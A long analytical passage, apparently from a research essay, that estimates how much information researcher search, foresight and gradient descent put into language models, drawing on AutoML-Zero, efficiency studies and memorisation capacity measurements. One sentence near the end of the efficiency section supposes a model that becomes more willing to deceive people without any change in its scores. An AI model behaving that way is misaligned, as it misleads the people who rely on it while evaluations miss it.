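The best evidence about b comes from much simpler tasks. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms among programs built from basic mathematical operations. Each program has one part that sets up its memory, one that makes predictions and one that learns from each example. The full list of 65 operations includes adding two numbers and multiplying a matrix by a vector. It leaves out calculus, so a program has to compute any gradients from simpler steps.

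In one of the easiest tasks, a program had to learn a linear function of eight numbers. Real and colleagues counted a program as successful if its error was lower than that of a standard linear model trained by gradient descent. About one random program in 10⁷ succeeded, so finding one takes log₂ 10⁷, or about 23 bits. For some other simple tasks the rate was as low as one in 10¹², or about 40 bits. A truly blind search would take more bits, because the researchers had restricted the programs to the necessary operations and to the length of a known solution.

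If only one in 10⁷ blind changes to a language model's recipe succeeded, the roughly two million small ablations that OpenAI could have afforded in 2024 would probably have produced no successes.

A search without foresight does better if it can build on partial successes. Real and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search, which made random changes to programs and kept copying the better ones. It was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. On data generated by small neural networks, random search found nothing. When the evolutionary search had only one such task to solve, it found a program with the answer written into it. With 100 tasks, it found backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradients.

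So blind variation can find the central algorithm of deep learning, at least when people have limited the available operations to the ones that algorithm needs. In a later search with far fewer restrictions, the best program classified small images with 84.1% accuracy, against 82.2% for a simple neural network designed by hand. It normalised its gradients and combined weights from different training steps, two techniques researchers had thought of long before. These searches were feasible because the tasks were so small that one processor core could test thousands of programs a second.

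Most automated searches for better architectures look far easier, and random search often does nearly as well as more advanced methods. Real and colleagues explain that these search spaces contain many good solutions because people build them from layers that experts designed. A high success rate in such a space therefore comes partly from human foresight.

### How long is a training program?

The length of a program gives another estimate of its design bits. The simplified backpropagation program in *AutoML-Zero* has 14 instructions. Choosing each operation from the full list of 65 takes about 6 bits, or 84 in total. Its memory has room for four numbers, eight vectors and two matrices, and specifying where all the instructions read and write takes another 84 bits. Its five constants, such as the learning rate, take about 50 bits if each needs three digits. The whole program takes about 220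 bits.

This is only an upper limit on the design bits, because many other programs would work equally well, and the probability of hitting any one of them is much higher than the probability of hitting this exact program. Renumbering the memory slots gives about 20,000 equivalent programs, which reduces the figure by 14 bits. Some instructions could also be reordered without changing the result, and many different learning rates would work as well.

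Code can also contain parts that do nothing. Automatic analysis removed roughly a third of the instructions from the best evolved program without affecting its predictions. Even code that does something may not reflect a programmer's choice. A commenter on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* imagines a programmer who may set only a few bits of an application, while the rest are random or follow mechanically from earlier code. The finished application could still depend on almost every bit.

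The program's length also depends on the programming language. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes one instruction in this language, but it would take many more in a language with only addition and multiplication of single numbers. The 220 bits don't include the work of inventing the language's built-in operations.

The earlier figure of 20,000 bits for a language model's recipe is also only an upper limit, and it covers everything the team inherited from earlier research as well as its own changes.

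### Why people design learning algorithms by hand

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that learning algorithms are especially well suited to human design. Automated design works best for algorithms that take so little compute that a search can test them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier is one example, since it can label thousands of pictures a second but has to capture details such as the shapes and colours of trucks.

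Learning algorithms, by contrast, rely on simple principles, such as gradient descent or the idea that something seen once will probably appear again, but they may run for weeks on a supercomputer. People can therefore describe a good learning algorithm briefly, but testing takes too much compute for them to try many bad ones.

Byrnes adds examples from engineering. People who wanted to build machines with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of random machines. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, and the first robot builders copied animal movement with motors and hinges. Researchers working on artificial photosynthesis use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in a particular place. Byrnes also pointed out in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm.

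The backpropagation program in *AutoML-Zero* is a partial exception to that last claim. But it supports his argument about compute, since the search succeeded on problems where each test took a fraction of a second. By comparison, each FineWeb ablation took about 1,100 GPU-hours.

Foresight also lets people reach designs that step-by-step improvement would miss. An engineer can draw a wheel and axle without first building a useful half-wheel, but natural selection can produce one only if each intermediate stage survives. According to Yudkowsky, freely rotating wheels are known to have evolved only three times.

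Still, Byrnes's argument doesn't imply that engineers know in advance what will work. His description of the usual engineering approach includes trial and error, and a person who writes every line of the code may have to try a hundred versions.

### Blind variation and selective retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all real gains in knowledge depend on blind variation and selective retention. People or organisms try things without knowing which will succeed, and keep what works. Variation can be blind in his sense even when some possibilities are more likely than others. A scientist's guesses can be much better than random ones, but he thought the knowledge that improves them came from earlier trials.

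There is plenty of evidence that researchers are poor at predicting which new ideas will work. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested a wide variety of published changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, using one codebase and fixed hyperparameters. Most of the changes didn't meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team used for its tests. To check for mistakes, the team contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the implementations of their techniques were correct.

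In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They tested 19 changes. Six improved the average benchmark score by more than twice the standard deviation between seeds, six lowered it by that much, and seven made no clear difference. After a strict correction for the number of tests, only two improvements remained, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

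These results may be too pessimistic, because neither team tuned the recipe for every change. But all the ideas had passed some tests before they were published, and a list of everything the inventors tried would probably contain even more failures.

Some changes work without anyone knowing why. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) reported that language models improved with several versions of a gated layer, in which one signal controls how much of another gets through. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Narang and colleagues found that two of these versions helped across all their main tests without slowing the model down. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) proposes an explanation but says the theoretical reasons are still poorly understood.

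It was reasonable to guess that gates would help in Shazeer's layers, even though nobody could derive the result. Researchers had used gates in neural networks since the 1990s and had already combined them with another type of layer in 2017.

Even the changes that fail reflect some foresight. Researchers seem to be very good at excluding hopeless ideas, but not at choosing among plausible ones. Of the 19 changes that Zhao and colleagues tested, 13 left the model about as good as before or better, whereas random edits to the training code would usually stop it from running.

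In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 specialists pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists who knew the topic judged each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. Even the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the results were known, averaged only 60%.

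A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons did better, scoring 64.4% on the same pairs and 77% on a full test set of 1,585. Every test pair included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-4.1 had scored about 52% before this training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller model, which reached 77.1% after training on past results, against 61.1% for GPT-5.

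If both ideas are equally likely to win, a prediction that is right 77% of the time provides 0.22 bits. That is close to the 0.28 bits estimated earlier for a small ablation, although those ablations compared datasets rather than methods. Foresight can therefore provide nearly as much information as a small experiment, but these models had to learn it from thousands of past experiments.

### How many proposed changes survive testing?

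The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s, provides a public record of progress. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records. The baseline took 45 minutes. Tuning the learning rate and changing how the model represents word positions reduced this to 31.4 minutes, and a new optimizer, Muon, reduced it to 24.9. The 17th record took 3.57 minutes. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that later cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations by improving low-level code for the chips.

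That is a 28-fold speedup over the baseline. At least one of the changes was useful well beyond the competition, since Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2. But the log includes only successful changes, so we can't tell from it what share of proposals worked.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, also recorded failed attempts. They had AI agents edit three training recipes, submit each change for testing and use the results to choose the next one. Of 1,197 changes, the agents kept 45. Another 592 ran properly but didn't improve on the best recipe so far, and the other 560 crashed or broke a rule, for instance by taking too long.

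Ning and colleagues also compared agents that could read the results of earlier trials with agents that could see only the current best score. In a contest called Parameter Golf, both groups started from the same recipe and submitted 200 changes. The agents that could read earlier results found 16 improvements, while the others found three.

| Proposals | Tested | Accepted | Share | Selection bits per accepted change |
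|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published Transformer changes (Zhao and colleagues) | 19 | 2 | 11% | 3.2 |
| Agents' changes to three recipes (Ning and colleagues) | 1,197 | 45 | 3.8% | 4.7 |
| Parameter Golf, with earlier results | 200 | 16 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Parameter Golf, without earlier results | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 6.1 |

By this measure, knowing the earlier results added about 2.4 bits of foresight per accepted change. However, Ning and colleagues ran each version only once, and much of the advantage came from knowing that the recipe was already close to the time limit for evaluation. Agents without the record of earlier results exceeded the limit on 61.5% of their trials, compared with 19% for agents with it.

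A log of full tests can also miss smaller ones. In *Prime Agent* (2026), AI agents working on a version of the speedrun often tried out an optimizer on made-up gradients before starting a training run. If the optimizer then works in its first training run, the log makes this look like foresight, even though a small trial had already ruled out other versions. Human researchers presumably do the same with small calculations and toy examples.

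### Adding foresight to the count

Suppose a team accepts 100 changes for a new model, and one in ten of its proposals works. Testing then supplies 3.3 bits per change, or 332 in total, which is within the earlier range for one model generation. The amount that foresight adds depends on how often blind proposals would have worked:

| Blind success rate | Design bits | From testing | From foresight |
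|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 432 | 332 | 100 |
| 1 in 10⁷ | 2,325 | 332 | 1,993 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 3,986 | 332 | 3,654 |

The last two rates come from searches for whole algorithms on toy problems, so they may be far too low for a single change to a working recipe. A random change to a learning rate could easily help one time in 20, but changes of that kind would not produce a new optimizer such as Muon.

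Many accepted changes seem to be the easier kind. For example, one of the seven changes that a team of AI agents accepted in *AutoScientists* (2026) only reduced a setting from 1/4 to 1/8. If one change in ten had a rarity of one in 10⁷ and the rest one in 20, foresight would roughly double the total, from 332 bits to about 620. If half were that rare, the total would be about four times as large. A factor of two to four seems a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured b for a real language model. Either way, the research loop would still contribute less than a kilobyte to one generation, not counting any data people wrote or chose.

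Much of this foresight came from earlier trials, as Campbell would have expected. The trained forecasters learned from past experiments, and the agents in Parameter Golf did better when they could read about previous failures. If we counted those trials as selection, we would credit less to foresight and more to selection, but the count would then cover decades of work by the whole field instead of one model generation.

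But some foresight comes from mathematics rather than from testing earlier models. Anyone who knows calculus can derive backpropagation from the chain rule. The search in *AutoML-Zero* had no calculus, so it had to find backpropagation by trying programs. Mathematicians may also have found the chain rule by trial and error, but they did so without training any networks.

The genome also preserves the results of past trials, but those results don't guide the next mutations the way past results guide researchers' proposals. AI agents now make some of these proposals, so part of the foresight in a new recipe may come from what an earlier model learned through gradient descent.

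## How much of AI progress comes from better recipes rather than more compute?

The research loop probably adds less than a kilobyte to one model generation, but even a short change to a recipe can save a great deal of compute. If a new recipe reaches the old one's score with half the compute, it is twice as efficient, and a lab that adopts it benefits as much as if it had doubled its chips. Researchers combine both kinds of progress in one quantity:

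effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Efficiency is relative to a starting recipe. If it triples every year for five years, it rises by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, so a training run of 10²⁴ operations with the final recipe would do as well as a run of 2.43 × 10²⁶ operations with the starting recipe.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in physical compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, or 3,125-fold over five years. Together with better recipes, that would multiply effective compute by about 760,000. On a log scale, better recipes would account for 41% of that growth and physical compute for 59%. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a lower growth rate for effective compute, about tenfold a year instead of the fifteenfold assumed here.

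The threefold gain is the uncertain part. Published estimates run from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

### How researchers estimate the gain

One way to measure this is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI did this for image classifiers in 2020. They found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that the result depends on the level chosen. Early models could reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. They might have needed vastly more to reach a hard one, in which case algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

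Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, which treats later models as larger and trained on more text than they really were. Their preferred version implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This gain of nearly threefold a year became the usual benchmark. They still found that growing compute had contributed more to performance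 than better algorithms had.

That estimate covers only pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and put scores from 38 benchmarks on a single scale, with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They described a model's capability C as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute under one recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, they needed models that shared a recipe but differed in size. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability each year with e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less compute.

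A small error in k changes this result a lot, because k divides the exponent. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, estimates from the three families range from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year.

Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, later called the evidence shoddy in a review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The 2024 paper assumed that all labs had equally good recipes at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated. Updated data also widened the paper's confidence interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

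Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gets a lower figure of about 2.5-fold a year by averaging four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for cheaper hardware. This measures how efficiently a finished model runs, which can improve at a different rate from training efficiency. The other three estimates concern training, and one is only about 1.09-fold a year because it leaves out every gain that depends on scale.

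### Catching up with the frontier

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, looked at models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen or so levels on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach that level. This amount fell by a factor of 16 per year for the median level, and the weighted average was a factor of nearly 60.

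Estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. The analyst recalculated without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, so the commenter withdrew that claim. But he still thought the wide spread showed that the method was unreliable. The analyst's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

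Labs that are behind can copy some of the leading lab's methods and train on text its model wrote. A high catch-up rate is therefore better evidence of how fast AI capabilities spread than of how much a frontier lab's own research loop adds.

### Which changes produced the gains?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the threefold yearly gain. They trained small Transformers with and without various changes to the activation function, position encoding, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and optimizer. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. All the tested improvements together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying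 their separate effects.

By contrast, the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only about 76-fold at small scale, even after including published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: better data, better tokenizers, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

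They then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. The advantage grows like this when the Transformer's loss falls faster with compute. Suppose the loss, apart from the part no model can remove, is proportional to C^(−p) for the LSTM and C^(−q) for the Transformer, where C is compute and q is larger than p. A Transformer can then match an LSTM trained with compute C by using compute proportional to C^(p/q), so it needs less compute by a factor proportional to C^(1−p/q). If p were 70% of q, this factor would double with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

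Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The second row refers to a correction that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2022. OpenAI's earlier scaling laws had implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The new "Chinchilla" rule was to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. This correction and the switch to Transformers together account for 88% of the total on a log scale.

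The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap. The largest Transformer in these scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure requires extending the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. Nobody knows how many developers followed OpenAI's old scaling rule closely enough to benefit from the correction.

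More recent data show little sign of further scale-dependent gains. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether extra compute raised scores on a multiple-choice exam more in later periods than in the year starting in late 2022. The estimated effect was larger in every later period, but never significantly. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues, whose two large changes both came before late 2022.

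If the gains depend on scale, the measured yearly rate of progress also depends on the recipe chosen for comparison. Suppose a lab uses the same mixture-of-experts recipe every year and only increases its compute. The recipe's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so that comparison shows no progress. Some of the apparent yearly progress in recipes may therefore come from using one old invention at ever larger scale.

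### What counts as a better recipe?

Training data is also part of the recipe, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. Patel and Han (2026) tested its effect directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while changing the architecture and training method reduced it 3.7-fold.

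Changing both at once reduced the compute needed by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, even though the separate savings multiply to 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap. The yearly figure is probably too low for frontier models, because the experiment left out post-training, synthetic data and tokenizers, and used too little compute to show most scale-dependent gains.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly matters. Much of it made large training runs possible, for example by preventing unstable gradients or fitting the computation into the chips' memory. Comparing small runs can't measure this benefit. Careful filtering may also help large models less, since they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

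Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explained most of the gains, although he saw signs that new architectures, optimizers and reinforcement learning were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI also gives a reason to doubt that new algorithms explain everything. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' architectures don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

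Some of the apparent gain from data is compute that the estimate leaves out. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. If we count only the student's compute, this looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. But developers had to train BERT first, so the two models together took slightly more compute than BERT alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models for this reason. Synthetic data creates the same problem when a larger model writes it.

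Post-training is even harder to measure, because companies rarely publish how much compute it takes. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute. But these models use more compute for each answer. Developers can also train a model on the kinds of questions found in benchmarks, which raises its measured efficiency more than its usefulness.

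Comparing two OpenAI models avoids some of these problems. GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute, but the later model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold gain each year. But the later model may have learned from a stronger one, in which case part of the gain again came from compute that the comparison leaves out.

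### Research needs compute too

Even a perfect estimate of the efficiency gain wouldn't show what researchers could have achieved without more compute. Most of a lab's research compute goes to work other than final training runs, much of it experiments. One commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that if compute had never become cheaper, most clever algorithms would never have appeared, because nobody could have afforded the trial and error behind them.

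Some ideas also prove useful only in large models. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. A lab limited to small models might have tested both and dropped them. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale.

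Conversely, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that scaling up may have led developers to find algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for improvements that work at a fixed scale and found more of them. We can't tell how many from the historical record, because compute grew throughout the period.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of how productive researchers are. Tadepalli compares a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency with research staff growing about 2.4-fold a year, which implies that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient. But experiment compute was growing even faster than staff. If we count that compute as research effort and use Tadepalli's higher alternative growth rate, each doubling makes AI only about 1.7 times more efficient.

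### How much of the improvement is that?

The table below shows what share of the growth in effective compute would come from better recipes if physical training compute grew fivefold a year. It leaves out MIRI's catch-up estimates because they don't measure progress at the frontier.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share from better recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 22% |
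| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 32% |
| Tadepalli, average of four estimates | 2.5-fold | 36% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3-fold | 41% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 53% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 59% |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year on its scale, and that better recipes alone would have produced about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed. That puts recipes' share of the improvement at 54%. But the estimate for recipes ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so their share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

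A reasonable guess is that better recipes account for about half of the progress in recent frontier models. The share may have risen lately, since Epoch AI notes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. The estimate would be lower if we credited compute with the gains from using old inventions at larger scale.

This is a share of the year-to-year improvement, not of a model's total ability. The estimates show that the research loop matters a great deal to performance, but they don't show that it accounts for half of the design, because a recipe produces no ability without gradient descent.

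Compute savings also don't measure how many bits of information the researchers' search supplied. The Chinchilla correction mostly changed one exponent in a formula, which takes about ten bits to specify to three digits, yet it cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 3.7. The tests that chose among minor settings may have supplied far more bits while saving much less compute.

Efficiency estimates are even less informative about a model's goals, because they compare models only by loss or benchmark scores. If researchers changed a reward function and the model became more willing to deceive people but scored the same, its measured efficiency would not change.

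## How much information does gradient descent write into the weights?

Researchers' testing and foresight together probably put less than a kilobyte of information into one model generation. Gradient descent sets the weights, which take up far more space. A model with 8 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes.

But the same network takes up 16 gigabytes before training starts, when every weight is still a random number. File size shows how much room the weights have, not how much gradient descent has written there. It helps to separate it from three other quantities:

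- Storage capacity is the most information about its training data that a network can hold.
- Learned information is what the network actually took from a particular dataset.
- Random detail is what remains of the starting weights and the order of the data. It takes up room in the file but makes little difference to what the model can do.

The weights seem to contain a lot of random detail. Arora and Zhang note that repeating a training run from new starting weights produces very different final weights but similar performance. Random detail also takes few bits to describe. A program expands a short seed into all the starting weights, so a 64-bit number is enough to recreate all 16 gigabytes of an untrained network.

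### How many bits can a weight hold?

Researchers measure capacity by training networks on data whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They drew all of these at random except the city of work, which followed from the employer. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, so one person's details come to

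log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits,

plus a few more for the name. Twenty million people come to about a billion bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li turned these facts into short biographies with varied wording and trained language models on them from scratch. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the fewest bits its weights must contain. Models of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

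The training recipe greatly affected how much the models stored. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Starting every useful passage with a special marker, similar to a website's name, cut that loss to a factor of 2. Adding this marker, which takes very few bits to describe, let gradient descent store ten times as many bits of useful facts.

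Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token, or 704 bits per string. They then calculated how many bits it would take to write down all the strings with the trained model's help. For example, if the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, that token takes 1 bit instead of 11. The number of bits saved over the whole dataset is the amount the model has memorised.

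As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million weights. That is equivalent to some 36,000 complete strings. Across models, Morris and colleagues estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the extra digits held almost no data.

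*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. The true range is probably wider. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits from a similar test with random labels, so the figure depends on the task and the training. All of these figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. The largest models in the random-string test had 20 million weights, so applying the result to a model with 8 billion weights means extrapolating by a factor of 400.

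Subject to those cautions, a model with 8 billion weights can hold roughly 16 to 29 billion bits, or 2 to 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained models of this size on 15 trillion tokens. That leaves room for at most about 0.002 bits per token, so the model has to lose nearly all of the exact wording of its training text.

Morris and colleagues saw this with real text. Small models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. When trained on more text than they could memorise, they kept less about each passage and got better at predicting new ones. When the dataset was large enough and contained no duplicates, the models could complete passages from it barely more often than passages they had never seen.

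### What did the network learn from its data?

A network may hold far less information than its capacity allows. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured learning by how short a message could be. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, but only Alice knows which of ten classes each picture belongs to, and she wants to send Bob these labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and all of them together take about 166,000 bits.

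A method called prequential coding does better:

1. Alice sends the first few labels in full.
2. She and Bob each train a network on those labels, using the same code and the same random seed, so their networks are identical.
3. The network predicts the next batch of labels. Alice sends only the information needed to correct the predictions, which takes fewer bits as they improve.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

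Alice never sends the weights, because Bob computes them himself. With the best network, the whole message took 45,300 bits, and the network classified 93% of new pictures correctly. Sending a network of similar accuracy as a list of 32-bit weights would take more than 428 million bits. By this measure, the information the network learned from the labels was at most about a ten-thousandth of the size of that list. The count leaves out anything the network learned from the pictures themselves, because Bob already had those.

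Blier and Ollivier separate the information in the network from the information in the labels by subtracting the bits it would have taken to send Bob the labels if he had started with the finished network. The remainder is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If a language model's loss is 5 bits per token for the first 100 tokens and 3 bits per token after that, the area is (5 − 3) × 100 = 200 bits.

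On random data the loss on new items never falls, so the area is zero. Blier and Ollivier also trained a network on random labels with a penalty for every bit stored in its weights, and the network stored nothing. The models in Morris and colleagues' test did store random strings, but they were trained on the same strings over and over, with no penalty for storage. Memorising a random string only moves its bits from the data into the weights, and it doesn't help to predict the next string.

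Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, developed this into a general measure of learnable structure. For a fixed amount of compute, they look for the program P that makes the following total as small as possible:

length of P + bits needed to write down the data with P's help.

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity. The other term measures what still looks random to a learner with that much compute. Repetitive text has low epiplexity because a short program predicts it. Random noise also has low epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than guessing.

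Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate a network's length from the area under its loss curve. They also use a more rigorous method from a separate paper, *Requential Coding* (2026). In this method, a "student" network learns from text that a "teacher" network generates, and each training step takes about as many bits to encode as the KL divergence between the two. The area under the loss curve usually gives an estimate several times larger than this method does.

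The area is still useful because a scaling law predicts it. If the part of the loss that depends on data is B/D^β after D tokens, as in the formula fitted by Ho and colleagues, adding up the excess over the final loss gives

area = β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β).

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the paper that introduced the Chinchilla rule, estimated β at 0.28 and B at about 411, with loss in nats. For a trillion tokens, the area is then about 100 billion bits, or 13 gigabytes. That is roughly 0.1 bits per token, a few percent of the bits needed to encode the text using the finished model.

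For 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives about 88 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion weights can't have learned that much, because its whole file is only 16 gigabytes. The area is too large partly because networks learn slowly. If a network needs a thousand examples to learn a rule that fits in one sentence, the area includes the bits lost on all thousand. It also includes anything the network learned and later overwrote. For a small model trained on this much text, the measured capacity of 2 to 3.6 gigabytes is a more believable estimate.

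### Comparing the weights with the genome

The human genome can hold at most 6 billion bits. Peck and Waxman give 7% as the minimum share of the sequence under purifying selection, and that share can hold about 420 million bits. The table compares both figures with a model of 8 billion weights.

| Measure of the model | Bits | Relative to the whole genome | Relative to the 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size, 16 bits per weight | 128 billion | 21 times | About 300 times |
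| Capacity, 3.6 bits per weight | 29 billion | 4.8 times | About 70 times |
| Capacity, 2 bits per weight | 16 billion | 2.7 times | About 40 times |
| Capacity, 0.8 bits per weight | 6.4 billion | 1.1 times | About 15 times |

For a model with a trillion weights, these ratios would all be 125 times larger. The fairest comparisons are between file size and the whole genome, since both measure storage space, and between capacity and the 7%, since both are meant to exclude what is random.

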